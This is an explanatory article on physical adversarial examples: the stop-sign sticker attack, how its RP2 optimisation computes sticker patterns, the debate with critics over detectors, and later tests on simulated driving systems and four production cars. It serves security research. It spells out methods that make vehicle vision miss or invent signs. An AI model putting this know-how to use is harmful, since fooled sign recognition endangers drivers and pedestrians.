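# The Stop-Sign Sticker Attack and Physical Adversarial Examples

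## What the attack was and how the stickers were computed

The stop-sign sticker attack is a computer-security experiment from 2017 and 2018. Researchers from the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, Stony Brook University and the University of California, Berkeley stuck two black and two white rectangles on a real US stop sign. They photographed the sign and fed the photographs to a neural network they had trained to recognise road signs. The network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". To a person, it still looks like a defaced stop sign.

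Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. A revised version by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, appeared at a major computer-vision conference. *Three Paper Thursday*, a column on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security group, called it perhaps the best-known paper on attacks in the physical world.

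The network in the experiment was a classifier, a model that gives one label to an image already cropped to a single object. A detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels each box. The vision system of an automated vehicle typically has a detector to find the sign and a classifier to identify it. The researchers cropped each photograph to the sign before giving it to the classifier, so the original experiment did not test a detector. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) extended the attack to detectors in a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*. They explained that detectors are harder to fool because they process the entire image and can use the context around an object.

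### Adversarial examples in digital images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. Researchers had known since 2013 that neural networks mislabel images after changes too slight for a person to notice. Random noise causes far fewer errors, even when it is much stronger than the perturbation, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

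Anyone who has the network can easily find that direction. Training a network involves computing a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and then computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels, with the weights fixed. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, raising or lowering every pixel by a fixed amount ε, whichever increases the loss. Slower methods take many small steps and find finer perturbations.

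An attack that requires the model's structure and weights is called a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and tries it on a model whose workings are unknown. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. The sticker attack was white-box and targeted.

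Evtimov and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming a white-box attacker. First, an attacker without access to the model can often query it and use its outputs to build a similar surrogate. Second, Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. By that principle, a defence has to hold against the strongest attacker, so researchers should study that attacker.

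### Printed photographs, eyeglass frames and a turtle

All of this assumed that the attacker could edit the image file. An attacker has no such access to the images from a car's camera, and it was unclear whether a perturbation would still work after being printed and photographed. A physical adversarial example is made by changing a real object, which a camera then captures as input to the model.

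Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested directly whether perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They computed perturbations for Inception v3, a standard classifier of everyday objects, printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out again. They did not design the perturbations to survive this process. With the fast method, and changes to each pixel limited to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the classifier mislabelled about 64% of the photographed images, against about 20% of photographs of unaltered ones. Some of the prints also fooled a phone app running a different model, a small transfer attack. The conditions were easy, though, with ordinary indoor light and the phone pointed more or less straight at the page.

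Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), confined the perturbation to an object that a person can wear. They printed patterned fronts for eyeglass frames, at about 22 cents a pair, and used them against face-recognition networks. One author, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of the photographs, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The sticker attack inherited two ideas from this work. One was to compute a single pattern over many photographs of the wearer, so that it would not depend on the exact pose in any of them, and the other was to penalise colours that a printer cannot produce. The subjects stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, so conditions were much more controlled than on a road.

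Working at the same time as the sticker team, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed changes of viewpoint in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, optimises the pattern over many simulated views instead of one image. At every step, the computer draws a batch of random transformations (rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise, errors in the printed colours), applies them to the object in simulation, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average log-probability of the wrong label across the batch. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle. Of 100 photographs taken from all around the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. It also labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

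Athalye and colleagues objected that the sticker method requires the attacker to take and prepare many photographs of each object, and that there is no clear way to extend it from flat surfaces to solid shapes. Eykholt and colleagues replied that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects, and that they had altered existing full-sized objects, whereas the turtle was a small replica. Athalye's objections matter little for road signs, which are flat and easy to photograph.

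### Why a road sign is difficult

Evtimov and colleagues chose road signs partly because a misread sign could be dangerous. Signs are also difficult to attack. They have large areas of flat colour, so a perturbation is harder to hide than in a busy photograph, and they stand outdoors, where the attacker controls neither the light nor the camera. A sign is a natural target for someone without access to the car's systems. An attacker who could already alter the images inside the car could feed it any picture and would not need stickers.

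Researchers disagreed at the time about whether such an attack could work. Lu and colleagues had printed perturbed signs in 2017 and reported that the perturbations failed as the camera's distance and angle changed. A working attack had to overcome four obstacles.

A car's camera captures a sign at shrinking distances as the car approaches, and at an angle that depends on the lane. Software then resizes each cropped image of the sign to the classifier's fixed input size, which was 32 by 32 pixels in this attack. When the original crop is small or oblique, resizing narrows the stickers and blends their colour into the surrounding red.

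Digital attacks change every pixel in the image, including the trees and sky behind the sign. An attacker on the street can't alter that background, which also varies with the viewer's position, so the whole perturbation has to fit on the sign's face.

The perturbations that work best in an image file are often too faint to survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues had found that their most refined method, again with a limit of 16, cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the image files but only to 60% on photographs of the prints, compared with 71% for unaltered images. Their cruder fast method lost almost none of its effect in printing.

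Later work has reduced this obstacle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes tests with limits of 2 to 16 on the same scale, using printed images and an iPhone. Ordinary digital attacks again failed once printed. Other attacks computed the loss from the model's predictions on the photographed prints and passed the correction back with a straight-through estimator, which treats a step with no usable gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. These attacks often reduced accuracy to zero, so faint perturbations can survive printing if the optimisation accounts for the printer. However, the targets were square pictures cropped from a printed sheet, which is an easier setting than a sign seen across a range of distances.

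A printer can make only some of the colours that a screen can show, and it reproduces even those inexactly. Sharif and colleagues found that printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixel values by 22.9 on average. This was more than ten times the average change of 1.7 that had fooled their networks when they altered images of a face digitally.

### The objective, term by term

The team's optimisation algorithm for computing a pattern that overcomes these obstacles is called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. The computer starts with some pattern, scores it, and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the score, and most of the ingenuity is in how that score is defined.

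The starting point is the targeted attack on one digital image:

minimise over δ:  λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the image of the stop sign, and δ is the perturbation, a grid of numbers added to the image's pixels. The classifier is f, and y* is the target label, "Speed Limit 45". The loss J measures how far the classifier's output is from that target. With the usual cross-entropy loss, J is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y*, so a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The term ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation, and the weight λ sets how much size counts. The size term keeps the perturbation from covering the whole sign, and the loss keeps it from shrinking to zero.

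A pattern that solves this problem works for one photograph and perhaps no other. RP2 therefore replaces x with a set of images x₁ to x_k and averages the loss over all of them, while keeping a single δ, since the attacker will put up only one set of stickers. Averaging favours patterns that work moderately well in every image over patterns that work very well in only one. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.9 in the first image and 0.01 in the second, for an average loss of about 2.4. Another pattern that gives it a probability of 0.5 in both images has a lower average loss, about 0.7, so the optimisation favours the second pattern.

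The images include both real photographs and synthetic variants. The photographs show the sign from various distances and angles and in different light; the 2017 experiments used 34. They capture physical effects without anyone having to know how to simulate them. The computer makes the variants by cropping the sign at random, distorting its shape and changing the brightness. This is an easy way to cover conditions that the photographer missed.

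The sign's angle and size vary between images, so a pattern added at fixed pixel positions would cover a different part of the sign in each one. The alignment function Tᵢ prevents this by applying to the pattern the same rotation, scaling or other change that the sign has undergone in image xᵢ. The objective in the 2017 version had no such function and added the same pattern directly to each cropped and resized photograph.

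To keep changes out of the background, the attack uses a mask, M, which is a grid the same size as the image with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M, pixel by pixel, removes any change outside the permitted areas. The mask is zero over the sky and over any part of the sign that the attacker wants to leave bare.

With a final term for printing, the full objective is:

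minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + (1/k) Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

NPS is the non-printability score, which the team took from Sharif and colleagues. For each pixel in the pattern, the computer multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour and every colour the printer can make. It then adds up the products for all pixels. If the printer can match a pixel's colour exactly, one of the distances is zero, so the product for that pixel is zero.

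Suppose the printer can make only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 is 0.5 away from each, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A pale grey of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores 1 × 0 = 0. A patch of 100 mid-grey pixels adds 25 to the objective and a white patch adds nothing, which pushes the optimisation toward colours the printer can reproduce. A real printer can make far more than two colours. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, found more than 10,000 distinct printable colours and reduced them to 30 representative ones to keep the calculation manageable.

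The score accounts for colours the printer can't produce, but not for day-to-day variation in how it prints the same colour. Athalye and colleagues encountered this variation in their 3D prints and instead added random colour shifts to the simulated conditions so that the pattern would work despite them.

### Where the stickers went, and why they look like graffiti

The objective does not determine where the stickers go, so Evtimov and colleagues had to choose the mask themselves. Their first sticker mask spelled out "LOVE HATE" to imitate ordinary graffiti, but it worked in only two thirds of the stationary test photographs. They suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier, so they looked for parts that had more.

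Their search relied on how the size term measures a perturbation, since different measures favor different shapes. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, while the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing one pixel by 4 and changing four pixels by 1 each both have an L1 size of 4. Under L2, the single large change still has a size of 4, but the four small ones together have a size of only 2. L2 therefore favors spreading a change thinly. L1 does not, so the smallest effective perturbation concentrates the change on the pixels where each unit of it affects the classifier most.

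Eykholt and colleagues turned this into a two-pass procedure. In the first pass, the mask covers the entire face of the sign and the size term uses L1. The perturbation shrinks to a few small regions where the classifier is most sensitive. The researchers then draw a new mask over those regions and run the optimisation again with L2 to get the final pattern. For the stop sign, the second mask consisted of rectangles, and the resulting pattern was solid black and solid white. Evtimov and colleagues attributed this to the small area. With so few pixels available, each had to change a great deal, and subtracting or adding as much as possible produces black or white.

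The rectangles also serve as a disguise. An invisible perturbation was hard to achieve on a road, so Evtimov and colleagues used one that they expected people to see and dismiss. Defaced signs are common, especially in cities, and a few black and white blocks could pass for vandalism or amateur abstract art. Sharif and colleagues had used a similar disguise, since glasses attract little attention. Evtimov and colleagues had not tested whether drivers would ignore the stickers, and they called for user studies to find out.

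The researchers printed the altered sign at full size on a colour printer, cut out the rectangles with scissors, and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil to place them. White on ordinary paper looked too dull in the photographs, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. Resizing still blurred the edges of the white stickers into the red, so they made those stickers larger than the algorithm had specified, and did the same with the black ones. The final pattern therefore combined the algorithm's output with corrections the researchers made after looking at failed photographs, and they credited their reported success rates to both.

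## Controlled tests on sign classifiers and object detectors

### Two classifiers, a lab test and a drive-by

No public classifier for US road signs existed in 2017, so Evtimov and colleagues trained their own. They chose 17 common sign types from the LISA dataset, which contains photographs of 47 types of US sign, and used at most 500 training images of each. Their small network, LISA-CNN, had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that gives each of the 17 types a probability. It labelled 91% of the test images correctly.

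To check that the attack did not depend on one network, the researchers trained another, GTSRB-CNN, on images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, using a published design known to read road signs well. They had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with American ones. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% accuracy. They computed a separate set of stickers for it, with "Speed Limit 80" as the target label.

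In the lab test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They used five angles at 5 feet, from head-on to 60 degrees, then fewer at greater distances, and only the head-on view from 25 feet onward. To keep the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate, they also photographed an unaltered sign from the same positions and counted only the positions from which the classifier read that sign correctly.

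For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and filmed while driving straight toward a sign held by a team member. They drove in a mostly empty parking lot, starting about 250 feet from the sign and traveling at 0 to 20 mph. They recorded each sign twice, kept every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign by hand and resized it for the classifier.

Besides the stickers, the researchers tested a full-size poster of a stop sign with faint changes across its whole face. They laid it over the real sign, and it looked like a faded stop sign.

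| Classifier and target label | Alteration | Lab photographs given the target label | Drive-by frames given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | Poster | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | Black and white stickers | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | "LOVE HATE" stickers | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | not tested |
| GTSRB-CNN, Speed Limit 80 | Stickers | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

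Some of these successes were narrow. LISA-CNN gave the target label an average probability of 81% for the poster but only 62% for the black and white stickers. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave the stickered sign a 37% probability of being "Speed Limit 45" and a 31% probability of being "Stop". Four of the five failures with the "LOVE HATE" stickers were also at 5 feet.

GTSRB-CNN was less consistent. Head-on from 15 feet, it labelled the sign "Speed Limit 80" with probability 0.98, but from 15 degrees to the side at the same distance, it labelled the sign "Stop" with probability 0.90.

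In the drive-by tests, the stickers failed when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues pointed out that a car that close could not stop in time, so these failures hardly weaken the attack. The small number of recordings is a bigger limitation. Neighbouring frames of a video look similar, so 33 frames from two approaches are much weaker evidence than 33 separate approaches would be.

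The attack also worked on other objects. A poster that altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign made LISA-CNN label the sign "Stop" in 11 of 15 photographs and give it another wrong label in the other four. In the 2018 revision of the paper, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug. A standard classifier of everyday objects then labelled the microwave a phone in 90% of photographs and the mug a cash machine in 71.4%.

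Evtimov and colleagues suggested that an attack with high success rates in both lab and drive-by tests would probably work in most real driving. Their tests, however, used no automated vehicle or object detector. The lighting varied from indoor to natural, but they did not control it or measure its effect, and nothing blocked the camera's view of the sign. The attack was white-box, and they left open whether a physical transfer attack would work.

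### "No need to worry"

A dispute over whether such attacks could threaten a car began a few weeks before the sticker paper appeared. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat physical adversarial examples. They reasoned that a perturbation might work from one distance, but an approaching car's camera would capture the sign from many, and a majority vote over recent frames would make a few mistakes harmless.

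The researchers altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and widely used object detector, then printed them on office paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO found the sign in 29% of the prints altered with their iterative method, against 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres the rates were almost the same, at 27% and 28%. The researchers also made larger altered prints, though still smaller than a real sign, fixed them one at a time to an actual stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely made a mistake, and its one notable error was to label an altered sign a sports ball in two frames.

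This was good evidence against the attacks they tried, but those attacks were weak because none of them searched for a pattern that would work from several distances. YOLO was also missing nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so a perturbation had little room to reduce detection further. One set of coarser patterns, computed for a classifier, even hid the sign from YOLO better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether someone could build an example that works from most viewpoints.

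Within days, Athalye (2017) answered the Illinois argument for classifiers in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI. It presented a picture of a cat that a classifier kept mislabelling as the picture was rescaled, rotated and shifted. Nicolas Papernot, a researcher on adversarial examples, had already commented in Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would probably use a pattern made to work from different angles. Athalye accepted part of the Illinois argument, because enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture by just 0.2% was enough to restore the correct label. To overcome this, Athalye optimised the cat picture over many random transformations at once, the approach behind the turtle described earlier. Athalye did not attack a detector, so the question about cars remained open.

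### The case against close-cropped signs

In October 2017, the Illinois group examined the sticker paper's much stronger attack. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors on the sticker team's own photographs and videos. They used YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. Both found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

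The group also explained why the original results might not carry over to cars. A car has to find a sign before classifying it, but the original tests used photographs already cropped to the sign. Cropping a photograph to the sign's edges and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a sign 40 feet away look nearly the same as one 10 feet away, though less detailed, and removes much of the slant. The stickers' apparent resistance to changes of distance and angle could therefore have come from the cropping.

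A detector's own boxes are much less exact. Researchers score a box by dividing the area where it overlaps the true box by the total area the two cover together, and they commonly accept scores of 0.5 or more. A box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass, since the overlap is then 2/3 of a box and the total area is 4/3, which gives a score of 0.5. Inside a detector, a pattern would have to keep working as its position in the box shifted.

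Lu and colleagues also noted that a 32 by 32 image has only 1,024 pixels, so an attacker needs to change few of them, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, or 4,096. YOLO also uses pixels outside the bounding box, where an attacker cannot put stickers. They found it puzzling that a network would make the same mistake across a range of distances and angles, and thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the variation. The turtle is evidence against this last point, because its pattern worked from viewpoints all around a solid object, and cropping does not remove that kind of variation.

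Lu and colleagues' experiment was less conclusive than their argument, because the sticker team had computed the patterns for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Running YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the videos therefore tested whether the attack transferred to a different kind of model. The detectors also had no label for speed-limit signs. The experiment showed that these stickers did not work on these detectors, but left open whether stickers designed for a detector would. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on one.

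In their 2018 revision, Eykholt and colleagues tested the effect of cropping by repeating the sticker attack with looser, partly random crops. The share of images given the target label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The original, neater crops had made the attack look stronger than it was, though it still worked on most images with the looser ones.

### Attacks designed for detectors

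By December 2017 both sides had made signs that fooled a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four Illinois critics, filmed stop signs as the camera approached and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across many frames. The pattern had to be large and obvious to work across views, although changes too small to notice were enough to fool the detector in a single image.

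Printing made the attack harder still. Of three patterns that worked digitally, two rarely fooled Faster R-CNN once printed. The third, the most extreme, worked better. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby. But it still detected the altered sign almost every time when the car was close and the sign stood against the sky. Lu and colleagues also tried confining the changes to a small area, as stickers would, but this worked only occasionally. They concluded that the imprecision of a detector's boxes is a natural defence.

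The sticker team reported more success with altering small areas of the sign. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports that YOLO v2 detected a real stop sign with two coloured rectangles on it, one near the top and one near the bottom, only when the camera was close. Evtimov and colleagues put that distance at 3 to 4 feet. The note did not disclose the algorithm. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) later gave the details. It adapts RP2 to a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real sign.

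The main change was to the loss. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box comes with a probability that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 labels. The detector reports a stop sign if any one of these boxes is confident enough, so an attacker has to suppress all of them. The new loss is the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the image:

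J_d(x) = max over all cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign")

Suppose three boxes cover the sign, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is the highest of these, 0.7, so the optimisation lowers the first box's probability until it drops below 0.4, and then has to lower the second box's as well. It succeeds when the highest probability is below the detection threshold, which is 0.25 by default.

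The researchers also had to add new viewing conditions to the optimisation, because their early patterns stopped working when the sign moved to a different part of the image. Different grid cells, with different surroundings, then had to detect it. The researchers placed the sign at random positions and rotations and varied its apparent size. This addressed the changes in position that the Illinois group had expected to disrupt an attack.

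The last change made the pattern smoother. The size term in the original objective produced speckled patterns that blurred together at a distance. The team replaced it with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1. The old term gives both rows the same size, but the new one penalises the second row less. A camera can still make out the second row's solid blocks from farther away.

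For each test, the researchers filmed the sign for several seconds, starting 30 feet away. They computed the patterns for YOLO v2. To test whether the attack transferred to another detector, they then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
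| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The Faster R-CNN figures probably overstate the attack's success. The version that Eykholt and colleagues used reported only objects detected with at least 80% confidence, so a pattern could count as hiding the sign just by lowering the detector's confidence below that threshold. They also gave no matching counts for an unaltered sign, so the detector may have missed the sign in some frames even without the stickers. The stickers worked least well when part of the sign, including a sticker, was out of the frame. In poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, the camera lost the detail of the pattern but still captured the sign's shape, colour and lettering,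 and the attack failed.

The researchers also made a first attempt at an appearing attack, which makes a model detect a sign that is not there. They stuck several copies of a patterned sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran a drive-by test with a proper control in *ShapeShifter*, driving towards a real stop sign and a conspicuously altered print placed side by side. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in all 405 frames and the altered one in only one. The attack transferred poorly to other detectors here too. Six of them recognised another of the altered signs as a stop sign in photographs taken from all 15 indoor positions.

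The Illinois group was right that fooling a classifier is a different task from fooling a detector, that the original stickers did not fool detectors, and that close cropping had made the results look better than they were. However, an attacker could include the obstacles the group described in the optimisation, as the sticker team did within months. The sticker team was right that a pattern could keep working as the view changed, but it had far too little evidence to expect that success against a classifier would carry over to most real driving.

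The majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard gives a rough way to judge the 2018 results. Outdoors, the poster and the stickers each hid the sign from YOLO v2 in more than half of the frames, so a vote over the whole video would miss the sign. With Faster R-CNN, the vote would detect it. But a real car would need only a short run of correct detections while it still had room to brake, and a total for the whole video does not show when in the approach the detector missed the sign.

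## Tests on whole driving systems and production cars

In an automated vehicle, the detector passes its results to tracking software, then to a planner that decides whether to stop, and then to a controller that works the brakes. A detector's error must get through all the later stages to cause a system-level effect, which is a change in what the whole vehicle does or displays.

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames, so the car doesn't lose track of a sign every time the detector misses it. Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, starts tracking an object after only four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row.

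Braking distance limits where the attack matters. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Under hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. Hiding the sign from a car closer than that achieves little, because the car has either started braking or can no longer stop in time. Hiding it from a car very far away achieves nothing, because the detector would miss an unaltered sign at that distance too.

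The car may also have information that stickers can't alter. If its map includes the stop sign, the car can stop even when the camera misses the sign, though a map won't include a new or temporary one. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that something is standing by the road but is little help in reading it.

### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They chose three hiding attacks: SIB (2019), FTE (2022) and the detector version of RP2. They tested five pairings of these attacks with four detectors, each time using an attack designed for that detector.

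The researchers stood full-size printed signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran the detectors on the footage to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. They then deleted detections at random in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

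The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. No attack made it cross the stop line at any speed where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, but the attacks' success rate averaged about 45% across the filmed distances. RP2 had the highest rate, at 71.2%.

RP2's figure greatly overstates how effective the stickers were. The table gives the share of filmed frames in which YOLO v2 detected each sign. The last row is for a redesigned version of the attack.

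| Sign | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RP2 stickers | 58.2% | 90.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Redesigned RP2 stickers | 63.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column combines four distance bands. Averaged over all nine bands, YOLO v2 detected the original RP2 sign 28.8% of the time, so the attack success rate is 71.2%. But YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Calculating the rate the same way for the unaltered sign, which the paper does not do, gives a "success rate" of 66.4% with no attack, so the stickers added less than 5 percentage points. They worked best at 4 to 5 metres, too late to matter, and between 10 and 20 metres YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

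Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a real car approaches a sign, in a method called SysAdv. Earlier attacks had weighted every apparent size of the sign equally when computing the pattern. But a sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so from a car moving at a steady speed it grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. The number of frames at a given size s is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records four times as many frames of a sign about 20 pixels wide as of one about 40 pixels wide. SysAdv samples sizes in that proportion. It also concentrates on distances from the braking distance out to where the detector begins to find an unaltered sign.

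These changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%. With the redesigned RP2 stickers, the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 25 mph. With the new size sampling alone, it ran the sign in nine runs out of ten, even though RP2's average success rate over all distances rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%.

The tracker helps explain why such a small change matters so much. Suppose it needs four detections in a row and the frames are independent. At 10 to 15 metres, the chance that any given four frames all contain a detection is about 34% with the original RP2 stickers and 0.02% with the redesigned ones.

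The simulator also modeled each detection as independent of the others, which is doubtful because a detector tends to find or miss a sign several times in a row. Runs of misses would help the attack and runs of detections would help the car, so it is hard to tell which way this biased the results.

The finding that earlier attacks were harmless also depends on how the car brakes. The researchers varied the tracker and braking settings for the FTE attack at 35 mph. With hard braking, the original attack still caused no violations. With gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused them in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. The car needs about 36 metres to stop at that rate, but YOLO v5 rarely detected the altered sign from beyond 30 metres. SysAdv caused violations in an average of 98% of runs across the same settings.

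The finding also does not extend to other objects. In the same simulator, the car hit a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt from an earlier study in about 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this rate to 82%.

### Four production cars

SysAdv was a white-box attack, but carmakers do not publish their detectors, so a real attacker would normally need a transfer attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Ningfei Wang had also led the SysAdv study. The researchers drew the four cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which result belonged to which car.

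One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing, the researchers tried three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, and did not measure whether the car would brake.

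All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful attacks, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. Neither attack hid the speed-limit sign from that car. The researchers reported the results to the manufacturers.

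Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate in the original papers, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported that it fooled a production car, but it failed on all four cars. Maps cannot explain the failures, because no map would include a sign set up temporarily on a roof.

Three runs are enough to show that an attack can work but not to rule it out, because an attack that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

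### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, and waited for up to a minute before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the last detection, but these three cars used spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

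This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and stores the sign after a single detection. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time has to succeed all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time has to succeed just once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

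Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate the success rates of earlier white-box attacks. They multiplied the rates for successive stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, instead of averaging over distances. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2 and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, but rose to 87.6% for SIB's appearing attack.

The multiplication probably exaggerates the effect, because a pattern that fools a detector once is likely to fool it again. The tests on the cars fit this explanation, since every combination either succeeded three times or failed three times.

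Memorization also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. The patterns may not have transferred to most of the cars' detectors.

The low speed may also have mattered. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. If the system checks for the sign once per second, a hiding attack that works on 90% of checks would succeed on every check about 10% of the time in the slow test and about 60% of the time at 25 mph. Hiding attacks could therefore work better in normal driving than in the test.

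### Signs that are not there

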